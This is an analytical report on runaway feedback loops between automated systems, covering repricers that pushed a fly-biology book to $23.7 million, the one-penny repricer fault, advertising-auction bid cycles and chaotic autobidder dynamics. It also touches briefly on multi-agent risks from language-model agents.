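# Runaway feedback loops between automated systems outside finance

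## What counts as a runaway loop between automated systems?

In a feedback loop, a system's output comes back to it as input. A microphone held near its own loudspeaker is a simple example. The microphone picks up a faint sound, the amplifier strengthens it, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks up the louder version, which is amplified again. Within moments the sound becomes a howl. Background noise is enough to start it.

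In this report, an automated system is software or a machine that acts on its inputs without a person approving each action. Two such systems form an interaction loop when each takes the other's output as input. The loop runs away when a price, volume, cost or effort keeps growing, or an exchange keeps going, until something outside the loop stops it.

Two systems can form a runaway loop without sending each other anything. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) uses the term "hidden feedback loop" for two systems that influence each other only indirectly, through the world. Repricers, programs that set a seller's price from competitors' prices, can form such a loop when each reads the other's price off a public page. Two sellers' repricers once raised the price of a single book to $23.7 million this way.

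These loops have attracted new interest because organisations now deploy language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that when agents from different organisations interact, the resulting failures can be beyond any one organisation's controls. This report excludes cases from financial markets, such as the 2010 "flash crash", one of the best-known examples of trading programs caught in a feedback loop.

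### Gain, delay and limits

Feedback is positive when the returning signal pushes in the same direction as the original change, and negative when it pushes against it. The terms do not mean good or bad. The howling loudspeaker is an example of positive feedback. A thermostat provides negative feedback by turning the heating off when a room gets too warm.

How large a disturbance becomes depends on the loop gain, the factor by which a change is multiplied on each full trip round the loop. If something disturbs a loop by 100 units, such as dollars or messages, the disturbance measures 100 × *g*ⁿ after *n* trips, where *g* is the gain.

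| Loop gain | Start | 1 trip | 2 trips | 3 trips | 4 trips | 5 trips | 10 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 | 33 | 11 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 207 | 249 | 619 |

The rows look similar for the first trip or two. By the fiftieth trip, the disturbance in the bottom row has grown to about 910,000, and the one in the top row has almost vanished. A loop with a gain below 1 does not run away, but its total effect can still be large if the effects of each trip add up. A disturbance of 100 then adds up to 500 at a gain of 0.8 and to 2,000 at a gain of 0.95 (the sum is 100 divided by 1 − *g*).

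Loop gain depends on both programs. If one program multiplies its input by 1.5 and the other by 0.8, a full trip around the loop multiplies a disturbance by 1.2, so the disturbance grows even though the second program shrinks it. An engineer who tests either program alone will not find this number. Reid and colleagues include a general version of this problem in their list of failure types. They call it the "single-agent evaluation gap", meaning that agents that each pass their own safety tests can fail once they operate together.

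The more obvious effect of delay is on how fast a disturbance grows. At a gain of 1.2, a disturbance grows a thousandfold in 38 trips around the loop. That takes more than a month if each program acts once a day, but only 38 seconds if each trip takes a second. A person checking the system every morning could catch the slow loop but would find the fast one only after the damage was done.

Negative feedback, which normally steadies a system, can also make it unstable when the correction is strong and based on old data. For example, a warehouse program might try to hold stock at a target level by cutting each day's deliveries by the size of any surplus. If stock is 100 crates above the target and the count is current, the surplus is gone the next day. If the count is one day old, the daily gap between stock and target runs 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0, 100, and so on without end, because the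 program keeps cutting deliveries after the surplus has gone and raising them after the shortage has closed. The swings die away if the program corrects only half of the reported gap, and widen if it corrects 1.2 times the gap.

A runaway loop stops growing when it reaches a limit. When the amplifier reaches its maximum power, the loop gain falls to 1 and the howl in the room holds at a steady volume. Software often has no such limit, or has one far above any sensible value. For example, a database field that stores a price of ten dollars can usually also store one of ten million.

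Limits on software loops mostly have to come from design. One such limit is an outside reference, a quantity the loop does not determine, such as a production cost or a fixed advertising budget, which holds the loop's values in place. Another is a stopping rule, a condition that makes a system stop responding. Reid and colleagues recommend stopping rules for language-model agents in the form of circuit breakers, which are hard caps on how fast an agent acts, how much it consumes in total and how often it calls a tool. They acknowledge that choosing the thresholds is difficult. A cap set too low halts ordinary work, while one set too high allows a good deal of damage before it stops the agent.

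### Harm at a steady rate

The middle row of the table, where 100 stays 100, shows a gain of 1. This is harmless if the quantity is a price that has moved once and stayed there. But if the quantity is a stream of messages, every message brings exactly one reply, and the stream never stops.

Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024), in *Loopy Hell(ow)*, studied such loops between internet servers. Some servers answer an error message with another error message, so when two of them are connected, each reply provokes the next. They write *A* and *B* for the way each server turns an incoming message into a reply. A loop exists whenever *B*(*A*(*m*)) = *m* for some message *m*, because the pair has returned to its starting message and will repeat the exchange. A loop can also pass through several kinds of message before returning to the first. They estimated that about 296,000 servers could take part in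 such loops. They inferred this number by probing servers and then testing a sample of pairs through a relay that limited the traffic, so it may include servers that have never been in a loop.

This loop does damage without growing. Christian Rossow, one of the three authors, explained in *Loop DoS*, an announcement from CISPA, the German research centre where they work, that the looping servers put load on themselves and on any network link between them. Several loops can run at once, and their loads add up.

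The internet already had a rule to stop misrouted packets from circulating forever. Every packet carries a counter, each router along the way subtracts one from it, and a router that finds the counter at zero discards the packet. This rule does not stop the loop between the two servers, because each error message is a new packet with a full counter. A rule that stops their loop has to count the messages going back and forth, since the exchange is what repeats.

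### Four patterns

Mathematicians sort the long-run behaviour of interacting systems into fixed points, where everything settles, limit cycles, where values go round the same track, and chaos, where they never repeat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of hazards that arise when AI systems interact, starts from that list. For documented cases a rougher division is more useful, one that an observer can apply to a price history or a server log without knowing the equations. Leaving aside loops that settle down, four patterns recur:

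- *Growth*: a price, volume or cost rises with each trip round the loop, as in the bottom row of the table.
- *Cycle*: values rise and fall repeatedly within limits, as the warehouse stock does.
- *Endless exchange*: every message or action triggers another, at a steady or a growing rate. The error-answering servers are the steady variety. If both servers sent two replies to every message instead of one, the traffic would double at each server, so the gain over a full trip would be 4.
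- *Arms race*: each side changes its methods in answer to the other's, usually with human developers making some of the changes.

A runaway loop is growth that ends only when something outside intervenes, or an exchange that never stops on its own. A cycle does not count, because it stays within its limits. Arms races are harder to classify. One round may take months, because somebody has to notice the other side's new trick and write a response, and people can decide that the next round is not worth the money. An arms race is a runaway loop only if the effort on both sides keeps rising, and showing that takes figures, not just a long list of moves and countermoves. The idea is much older than the software, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites Richardson's 1960 work on feedback that leads to military conflict.

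### Where the boundary lies

Many software failures look like runaway loops but aren't. Cutting the connection between the two systems, in practice or in thought, settles most doubtful cases. If the growth or repetition stops, the loop was sustaining it; otherwise, the cause lies elsewhere. Control engineers use the same step to study a loop, breaking it at one point and observing what happens to the signal.

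A language-model agent that gets an error from a command and then runs the same command two hundred times is a single automated system with a fault. The agent does work in a loop, which Reid and colleagues describe as planning a step, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. But if the command fails because a file is missing, nothing outside the agent reacts to the repeated attempts. Sculley and colleagues drew a similar line for machine-learning models, separating the "direct" loop, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from the hidden loop between two systems. An agent becomes part of an interaction loop when its repeated attempts change the behaviour of the system that receives them. This happens if the attempts overload a server, the overloaded server fails more requests, and each failure leads to more attempts.

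Many programs failing together can also be mistaken for a loop. If a hundred agents running on the same language model misread the same unusual invoice on the same morning, they have a shared fault, because each would still make the mistake if it were disconnected from the others. Reid and colleagues call the underlying condition model monoculture, in which systems with a common model or training history have common blind spots. An error that passes from one program to a second and on to a third is a chain, and becomes a loop only if the last program's output feeds back into the first.

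The same visible result can arise with or without a loop. Reid and colleagues give the example of a group of agents that all endorse one wrong conclusion. The agents may share a model and have each gone wrong independently, or they may have swayed each other over several rounds of discussion. Only the discussion is an interaction loop, and telling the two apart requires a record of who said what, and when. Programs that react to a common signal are a borderline case. They form a loop only if their actions change the signal they all read next; otherwise they are just doing the same thing at the same time.

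People who quarrel through software produce the same pattern of feedback. Two wiki editors can undo each other's changes for weeks, each reversal provoking the next. But a person decides on every edit, so neither side is an automated system, even if they press an "undo" button instead of retyping the text. If one editor writes a script that undoes the other's changes unattended, only that side is automated. If both do, the quarrel becomes an interaction loop, even though a personal dispute started it. Cases where a person approves each action only in form are harder to classify. Reid and colleagues describe reviewers who face so many requests that they approve them without properly checking them, and a loop with such a reviewer may behave much like one with no person in it.

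Whether an attacker started the exchange doesn't determine whether it counts as a runaway loop. In an ordinary flooding attack, the attacker has to keep sending traffic to the server, and the flood stops when the attacker does. The server's replies don't sustain the flood, so this is not an interaction loop. The error-answering servers do form a loop, even though an attacker may start it with a single packet carrying a forged sender's address, because the two servers generate all the traffic after that. According to Dark Reading's *300K Internet Hosts at Risk for 'Devastating' Loop DoS Attack*, even the attackers can't stop the exchange once it is under way. If the attacker stays involved and rewrites the attacking software each time the defenders improve theirs, the pattern is an arms race, and the evidence should show whether each side's changes actually followed from the other's.

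## How did two pricing programs take a book to $23.7 million?

In April 2011 a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book by Peter Lawrence that fruit-fly researchers consult regularly. The book was out of print, but Amazon had 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones. The cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91 and the other cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

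Eisen (2011) writes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, a blog post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that he at first took the prices for a joke. The next day both copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and the gap between them had narrowed from over $400,000 to under $5,000. By that evening the more expensive copy had risen again, to $3,536,675.57. Eisen compared the prices and found two recurring ratios. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of the seller bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

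The more expensive copy peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 shipping. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again about 1.27 times as much. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. Profnath's rule could not have produced that drop, so the change almost certainly came from outside the feedback loop.

### Two rules that made sense alone

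Eisen found profnath's rule easy to explain. He presumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin, for example by charging $9.98 when a rival charged $10.00.

The other rule puzzled him, because a seller who always charges more than a visible rival should get no orders. He favored the explanation that bordeebook did not own the book. It had far more customer ratings than profnath, about 125,000 in a year against 8,000, and some buyers will pay extra for a seller they trust. If an order came in, bordeebook would buy profnath's copy and send it on, so its price had to cover that purchase and leave a profit. At the 19 April prices, that profit would have been $28.74 before fees and postage.

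This is Eisen's conjecture, based on the prices and the ratings. *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011) suggests that a seller might also charge more because buyers may take a higher price as a sign of a better copy. Gregory worked for a rare-book dealer that sets its prices by hand, and he too was judging other sellers' methods from outside.

The price climbed because profnath's small discount was paired with bordeebook's large markup. Each rule is harmless against a rival whose price stays fixed. If the rival charges $100, profnath's rule sets a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's sets $127.06, and neither price changes after that. Two sellers who both used profnath's rule would take about 204 rounds to halve their prices.

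### The arithmetic of the rise

One full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268429, the loop gain. At this rate a price doubles roughly every three rounds and grows by a factor of about 10.78 in ten. The more expensive copy was listed at $2,198,177.95 when first seen. Ten rounds from that price give a figure within $50 of the recorded peak, and rounding in the two ratios accounts for the difference. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), citing CNN, says Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, which fits about one round a day.

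Nobody recorded the start of the rise. If profnath's copy started near $106.23, the price to which it later returned, about 41 rounds had passed before anyone in Eisen's laboratory saw it. At one round a day, the loop would have started in late February. Because the price grew so fast, changing the assumed starting price has a fairly small effect on the estimate, which would be about 45 rounds from $35.54 and about 34 from $500.

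| Rounds since the assumed start | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the dearer copy | $135 | $1,455 | $15,700 | $169,000 | $1.8 million | $19.7 million |

For about the first ten days, a person glancing at the page might have assumed the price was high because the book was scarce. The later prices were absurd but did little damage, since anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy for less than $40.

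### What would have stopped it

A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the escalation. If profnath had capped its price at $200, the price would have started at $106.23, reached $200 in the third round and stayed there. Bordeebook would then have charged 1.270589 times $200, or $254.12, and kept its price there. A program at its ceiling no longer responds to its rival's price, so the loop gain falls to zero.

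A third seller with a fixed price could also have stopped the rise, provided that profnath's program undercut the cheapest rival and not bordeebook in particular. With a third new copy at $120, profnath would have settled at $119.80 and bordeebook at $152.21. With a third copy at $5,000, the rise would have stopped later, with profnath at $4,991.50 and bordeebook at about $6,342. A fixed price from outside the loop works only if one of the programs uses it. The 15 used copies on the same page had fixed or at least ordinary prices but didn't stop the rise, presumably because both programs ignored used copies.

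The loop had not resumed about a week after the reset, when The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* reported that profnath had dropped out. By then bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while a larger seller offered one in better condition for $197.67.

Amazon now keeps offers with "significantly high prices" out of the Buy Box, the most prominent offer on a product page, and may also bar them from advertising, according to the policy quoted in *A Price Conscious Marketplace and Market Efficiency*, a think tank's analysis of a German investigation. In February 2026, Germany's competition authority said Amazon must stop or adapt these controls. Hiding an overpriced book would protect shoppers, but it would not by itself stop two repricers from raising the price further if each could still read the other's offer.

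### What repricers usually do

Eisen thought his laboratory could not have found the only spiral of this kind. But Gregory said that competition pushes down most automated prices in the used-book trade. Many books end up at one penny, and the seller profits from the shipping charge.

Programs that read each other's prices, as these two did, are common. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2021) studied hourly prices from five major online retailers and found that those that changed prices faster appeared to follow automated rules based on rivals' prices. Small sellers can buy such rules as a service. *Pricing Algorithms Out of the Box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2025) surveyed these products, which range from fixed rules like those in the book case to programs that learn their own pricing strategies.

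The economist Leon Musolff measured the effect of repricers on Amazon in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*. He used a repricing company's data to compare prices before and after sellers switched on its software. These sellers cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. In the paper's online appendix, which covers 27,314 offers, prices fell by about 7% on the day of activation and kept falling over the next two months, while the offers' share of time in the Buy Box rose by about 9 percentage points from 26%. The effect may not hold for every kind of seller. Among 4,035 offers whose sellers also reported costs and sales, the price drop was smaller and not statistically significant.

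If two programs both undercut, sellers face the opposite problem from the book case, because the price falls until one program reaches its minimum. Repricing companies responded with a rule that undercuts a rival down to a floor and then jumps back to a high price.

Suppose seller A sets a floor of $20 and a ceiling of $30, and seller B charges ten cents less than A. They undercut each other in ten-cent steps from $30 to $20. A then jumps back to $30. To stay ten cents below A, B goes up to $29.90, and the descent begins again. The price averages about $25. Economists call a similar pattern an Edgeworth cycle, and researchers have found such cycles in advertising bids.

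A's floor and ceiling keep this loop from running away, but it can still raise the average price shoppers pay. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that when a seller with fewer than six serious competitors adopted a resetting rule, competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. In the paper's model, the average price over a cycle equals the price a monopolist would charge.

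The result depends on which pricing rules the sellers use. In the model, two undercutting programs push the price down to cost, and so do two resetting programs. Prices cycle only when one program undercuts and the other resets. Adding a second undercutter breaks the cycle, because the two undercutters keep following each other down instead of following the seller that has raised its price. In the appendix, Musolff also finds weaker and less clear effects on market prices when the analysis includes crowded markets.

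Cycles were fairly rare in his data, even though every product had at least one seller with a repricer. His detection program counted a cycle only if the price fell in at least seven steps between peaks and the pattern occurred at least four times in a row. By that strict test, exactly one offer on a product was cycling 1.49% of the time. A separate test was designed to detect price wars, meaning long runs of price cuts. Both tests would miss a case like the fly book, where prices only rise, so the study gives good evidence on cycles and undercutting but almost none on how often prices spiral upwards.

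Sellers can still build such a loop. The repricing menus that Musolff reviewed let sellers price above a competitor as well as below, and at least one let them enter the difference as a percentage. But sellers could also set minimum and maximum prices, and the two booksellers lacked the safeguard of a maximum.

On Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, pricing algorithms raised some prices and lowered others. In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Wieting and Sapi (2021) followed around 2,800 popular products for more than two months. Buy Box prices were particularly high when two algorithmic sellers competed among a medium number of sellers. Algorithmic sellers lowered the price when there were enough competitors. They also lowered it on products with only one seller, which Wieting and Sapi attribute to managers' inability to adjust thousands of prices by hand.

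*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) examines learning programs that manage both prices and advertising for sellers. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, prices climb higher when shoppers compare more products. Shoppers on Amazon typically scan just 15 products.

Whether these price increases count as collusion depends partly on the definition. In ordinary price-fixing, competitors agree on a price. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, agreed in 2015 to plead guilty to price-fixing after writing code to carry out such an agreement. A resetting rule needs no agreement, but relies on the rival's program to follow a price increase by itself. Economists call this tacit collusion when it keeps prices above the competitive level. Fisher (2025), in an article distributed by the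 American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, argues that price cuts from real pricing algorithms are short-lived and give way to higher prices. Musolff's evidence on resets supports part of that claim, but the Bol.com results are too mixed to make it a general rule.

### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accuses Amazon of exploiting rivals' automatic price matching on a much larger scale. Part of its September 2023 lawsuit against the company concerns a pricing program called Project Nessie internally. According to *Date set for for epic Amazon-FTC antitrust showdown*, a Register story reposted by Focus Technica, the FTC alleges that Amazon saw competitors matching its prices and built a program to raise its own as far as they would follow. It puts the resulting excess profit at $1.4 billion.

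As the FTC describes it, Nessie could raise prices without a runaway loop. If Amazon raises a $20 item to $22 and a rival's program matches it, both can stay at $22. The increase stops at the price the rival will no longer match, and Amazon profits from knowing that price in advance. Eisen had noticed the same opportunity in 2011, when he could predict the two booksellers' next prices to five significant digits and began to think about ways to exploit this.

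Amazon disputes the account. PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case* reports Amazon's reply that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool, which Amazon says it stopped using several years ago. Amazon says the tool kept price matching from pushing prices down to unsustainable levels. If so, Nessie limited a downward feedback loop. The same program could in principle have done what both sides describe, so the useful evidence would be which prices it raised and how far above cost they already were.

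No court has yet ruled on whether the FTC's account is right. The trial was originally due to begin on 13 October 2026, but *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* (Koenig, 2026) gave the planned start as late March 2027. Two days after that report, the judge refused to postpone the trial (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). In mid-October Amazon asked the judge to throw out the Nessie claims (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). At the start of December each side was still opposing the other's attempts to narrow the trial (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*).

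### The one-penny fault

Between 7 and 8 pm on 12 December 2014, prices for goods from many independent sellers on Amazon's UK site fell to as little as one penny. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) traced the affected offers to a single repricing tool, RepricerExpress.

Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) called the fault a "self-reinforcing loop", which would make it more like the book case. In principle, if the tool had lost its clients' minimum prices, two clients selling the same product could have undercut each other down to a penny. But a £20 item falling one penny at a time would need almost 2,000 cuts to get there, or more than one every two seconds for an hour. A shared fault in the tool more easily explains why so many prices collapsed together. The public evidence doesn't settle the question. Packet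 Storm's *Amazon glitch leads to items being sold for almost nothing* (2014) quotes the tool's chief executive, Brendan Doherty, as saying the company was still trying to identify the cause.

Sellers lost much more than in the book case, because shoppers ignore a book priced at $23.7 million but quickly buy a video game priced at a penny. Craig Constantinides, owner of the retailer Go2Games, told Channel 4 News that his company had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods.

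## Do automated advertising bidders settle down when they bid against each other?

Repricers on Amazon sometimes produce price cycles. Bidding programs were already producing them in 2002, in the auctions that search engines use to sell advertising space beside their results. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, and the search engine ranks the ads by bid. The top place draws the most clicks. The auction never closes, so advertisers can change their bids at any time, and the search engine reranks the ads when they do. For each click, an advertiser pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the next bid below its own in a second-price auction.

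### Sawtooth bids at Overture

Overture, a search-advertising company that Yahoo bought in 2003, ran first-price auctions. *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) explains why the bids would not settle. Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to advertiser A and 80 cents to advertiser B, and the minimum bid is 5 cents. A bids 5 cents, B bids 6, and they keep outbidding each other by a cent until B bids 60. To regain first place, A would have to pay 61 cents for a click worth 60, so it accepts second place. The minimum bid is enough to hold that position, so A drops to 5 cents. B now needs only 6 cents to stay first, so it drops too, and the bidding starts to rise again.

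Some advertisers apparently left this work to Overture's software. The advertiser entered the most it would pay for a click, and the program raised the bid one cent at a time to get the best place within that limit. It also cut the bid whenever a lower one would hold the same place. When two advertisers ran such programs on the same keyword, a chart of their bids showed a sawtooth pattern.

Edelman and Ostrovsky studied bids in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from 15 June 2002 to 14 June 2003 and found the sawtooth pattern on most keywords most of the time. Advertisers appear in the records only as arbitrary codes, so we can't tell from them how many of the cycles involved two programs bidding against each other.

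Zhang and Feng (2005), in *Price Cycles in Online Advertising Auctions*, measured the cycles on one Overture keyword with 49 bidders and 1,613 bids. A typical raise was 2 cents, a typical cut was about 20 cents, and a full cycle took about 23 bids. In their model, the climb in bids can also end early, when the advertiser that values a click more jumps to the highest bid its rival could afford.

A bidder that compared profits would stop raising its bid well before it reached its limit. Edelman and Ostrovsky assume that an ad in second place gets 77.7% as many clicks as the top ad. At that rate, A earns more at any given moment from second place at 5 cents a click than from the top place at anything above 17 cents. A program that keeps raising its bid to its owner's limit of 60 cents therefore earns its owner less than it could.

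The cycles can also lower the search engine's income. If one ad place is for sale and the price is at each step from 5 to 60 cents for an equal amount of time, the average payment is 32.5 cents a click. A second-price auction with honest bids would bring in 60 cents a click.

To estimate the real loss, Edelman and Ostrovsky treated each advertiser's highest bid in a week as the value of a click to that advertiser, then calculated what a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction would have earned. This design extends the second-price auction to several ad positions by charging each advertiser for the value the others lose because of its presence, which makes honest bidding the best strategy in a single auction. Revenue would have been 7% to 9% higher on popular keywords, those averaging ten or more bidders, but across all keywords it would have been only 66% to 76% of what Overture's auctions earned.

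Edelman and Ostrovsky consider the popular keywords more relevant because valuable keywords were attracting more bidders. They also call their estimates lower bounds, since an advertiser's highest bid may be well below what a click is worth to it. But the calculation replaces the whole auction design, so neither figure measures the cost of the cycles alone.

### Cycles under second-price rules

By 2005 Google and Yahoo both used auctions based on the second-price rule. Under that rule, an advertiser saves nothing by lowering a winning bid as long as the ad keeps its place, which removes one cause of the sawtooth pattern in bids.

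The top ads still changed places often. In *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, the working-paper version of the same study, Ostrovsky and Edelman recorded the rankings for ten keywords about every seven minutes for nearly two weeks. Ads stayed on top for a median of 14 minutes on both search engines. For "mesothelioma" on Yahoo, two websites took turns at the top for three hours, never holding it for more than 21 minutes. For "car rent", Travelocity stayed on top of Yahoo's list throughout. Ostrovsky and Edelman could see only the rankings, not the bids, and they acknowledge that technical causes could explain some of the changes.

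*Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* (Zhang and Feng, 2011) provides better evidence. It uses bids on one keyword from Baidu, the Chinese search engine, for April to July 2009. The bids repeatedly rose gradually and then collapsed, even though Baidu used a second-price auction. The data recorded bids only when somebody clicked on an ad, so some changes are missing.

The explanation starts with a tactic called bid jamming. If the top advertiser bids $5 and the second bids $3, the top advertiser pays $3 a click. The second advertiser can raise its bid to $4.99 without paying more, because its price depends on the bid below its own. The top advertiser now pays $4.99. If its clicks are worth only a little more than its rival's, it does better to drop to the minimum bid and take the cheaper second place, and the bids start rising again.

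This explanation assumes that advertisers like to raise a rival's costs when they can do so for free. Zhang and Feng consider this realistic because a rival with a daily budget will then run out of money sooner. They acknowledge that the resulting equilibrium is less robust than the one in their first-price model.

Cycles are less likely when one advertiser values clicks far more than the other, or when the two places attract similar numbers of clicks. In an example from the 2005 paper, a click is worth 30 to one bidder and 1 to the other, the minimum bid is 0.05, and second place gets 70% as many clicks as the top. By always bidding 1, the stronger bidder earns 29 for each click in the top place. In second place at the minimum bid, it would get only 0.7 clicks for each of those and earn about 21, so it stays on top and no cycle forms.

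### How one autobidder changes another's price

Advertisers increasingly use autobidders, programs that bid to meet an advertiser's stated target or budget. A common target is a return-on-spend constraint, which requires the total value an advertiser wins to be at least a set multiple of what it pays. Suppose an advertiser will pay up to $2 per purchase on average. If the autobidder predicts that 5% of clicks on an ad will lead to a purchase, each click is worth 10 cents. The autobidder multiplies each click's value by the same number, called the bid multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, it bids 15 cents for that click.

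Bidding above value can make sense because the constraint applies to the total. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an autobidder that bids exactly its values wins items worth 8 and pays 7. If it raises all its bids by a sixth, it also wins an item worth 7 at a price of 8. It then pays 15 for items worth 15, which just meets the constraint.

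The autobidder finds this multiplier by trial and error. It raises the multiplier when it is winning more value than it pays for and lowers the multiplier when it is overpaying. This is negative feedback, but in a second-price auction the price depends on another bidder's multiplier, which is also changing.

Paes Leme and colleagues show what can follow in a market with three bidders and three items, whose values are:

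| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bidder 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If every multiplier is 2, each bidder wins its favourite item and pays 2 for it, exactly what it is worth. Now raise bidder 1's multiplier to 2.2:

1. Bidder 1's bid for item 2 rises from 2 to 2.2. It still loses the item, but bidder 2 now pays 2.2 for something worth 2.
2. Bidder 2 is overpaying, so it lowers its multiplier, say to 1.8. Its losing bid for item 3 falls to 1.8.
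3. Bidder 3 now pays 1.8 for an item worth 2, so it raises its multiplier, say to 2.2.
4. Bidder 3's losing bid for item 1 rises to 2.2. Bidder 1 is now overpaying and lowers its multiplier.

The original rise has now led to a fall. The next pass around the loop turns that fall into a rise, and the multipliers keep swinging. The correction arrives late because it first passes through two other bidders, much as the warehouse program corrected its stock using an old count.

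With two bidders, a rise in one's multiplier lowers the other's, which raises the first still further, until one is high and the other low. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that two bidders always settle if their multipliers stay bounded and the market consists of many small items. In simulations, rings of four bidders also settled, with high and low multipliers alternating around the ring, but rings of five kept cycling.

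Bidders can settle on a poor result. In a two-bidder market where each bidder values its favourite item at 2 and the other at 1, one resting state gives both items to the same bidder. The items are then worth 3 in total, instead of the 4 they would be worth if each bidder got its favourite. Which bidder gets both depends on the multipliers' starting values.

Larger markets can behave in more complicated ways. When Paes Leme and colleagues linked three rings of three bidders, the multipliers became quasi-periodic, meaning they followed two rhythms that never quite lined up, so the pattern stayed orderly but never repeated exactly. The team also proved that some markets can imitate logic gates, so working out whether a market has a stable resting state can be as hard as solving a difficult logic puzzle.

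These autobidders settle down in first-price auctions, the format that produced the sawtooth at Overture. An autobidder that pays its own bid overpays whenever its multiplier is above 1 and has money to spare whenever it is below 1, whatever its rivals do, so every multiplier settles at 1. Overture's programs behaved differently because they kept searching for the lowest bid that would hold a place. Paes Leme and colleagues note that using one multiplier for every item may not be the best strategy in a first-price auction, so a more sophisticated autobidder might not settle.

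### Chaos in a two-item market

A quasi-periodic market is still fairly predictable. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proved that autobidders can also behave chaotically. Chaotic values never repeat, and a tiny difference at the start grows until it makes any long-range forecast unreliable.

Their simplest market has two bidders and two items. With the values used above, each bidder's favourite is worth 2 and the other item 1. If both start with the same multiplier *m*, each wins its favourite and pays *m*, which leaves a surplus of 2 − *m*. They then update their multipliers in rounds:

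new *m* = *m* × e^(*η*(2 − *m*))

The learning rate, *η*, sets how strongly an autobidder reacts to the last round. The multiplier stops changing at 2, where the surplus is zero. Near 2, each round multiplies a small deviation by a factor of 1 − 2*η*. When *η* is 0.5, the factor is zero, and a multiplier that starts at 1.90 or 1.91 is within 0.003 of 2 after one round. When *η* is 1.7, the factor is −2.4, so the multiplier overshoots 2 by more each round.

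The table follows those two starting points at a learning rate of 1.7.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First start | 1.90 | 2.25 | 1.47 | 3.63 | 0.23 | 4.63 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 3.68 | 0.21 | 4.43 |
| Second start | 1.91 | 2.23 | 1.52 | 3.45 | 0.29 | 5.34 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 6.45 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

For the first few rounds, either row can be roughly predicted from the other. By round 10, the first multiplier is more than 40 times the second. Neither grows without limit, because a high multiplier makes both bidders overpay, which leads to a sharp cut in the next round.

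Biologists know this formula as the Ricker model, which describes fish populations that grow when small and crash when crowded. It is closely related to the logistic map, new *x* = *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*), the standard textbook example of chaos. Both formulas multiply the current value by a factor that shrinks as the value rises, linearly in the logistic map and exponentially in the Ricker model.

Anagnostides and colleagues derive the logistic map itself from a different market, where a single autobidder faces reserve prices (minimum prices set by the seller) and no rival reacts to it. An autobidder that overcorrects can therefore behave chaotically on its own, so erratic bids in an auction log would not prove that two programs were destabilizing each other.

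The proof of chaos for the two-item market covers learning rates above about 1.61. It relies on finding a cycle that repeats every three rounds, because a 1975 theorem by Li and Yorke shows that any continuous rule of this kind with such a cycle also has chaotic paths.

### From constructed markets to live auctions

The chaotic two-item result requires a large learning rate and equal starting multipliers, and it disappears if the multipliers can't fall below 1. There is no reason to let them go lower, because in a second-price auction, bidding with a multiplier of 1 already avoids every item priced above its value. With that floor, the multipliers in both rows of the table reach 1 in round 4 and then cycle between 1 and about 5.5 instead of varying chaotically.

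Anagnostides and colleagues therefore also built markets in which the multipliers change continuously and stay above 1. They proved that such markets can imitate Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit known for chaos, as closely as desired. They have numerical evidence that the imitation is also chaotic, but they did not do the rigorous computer-assisted check that exists for the original circuit. This version does not depend on large steps, but it needs a carefully designed set of items, values and reserve prices.

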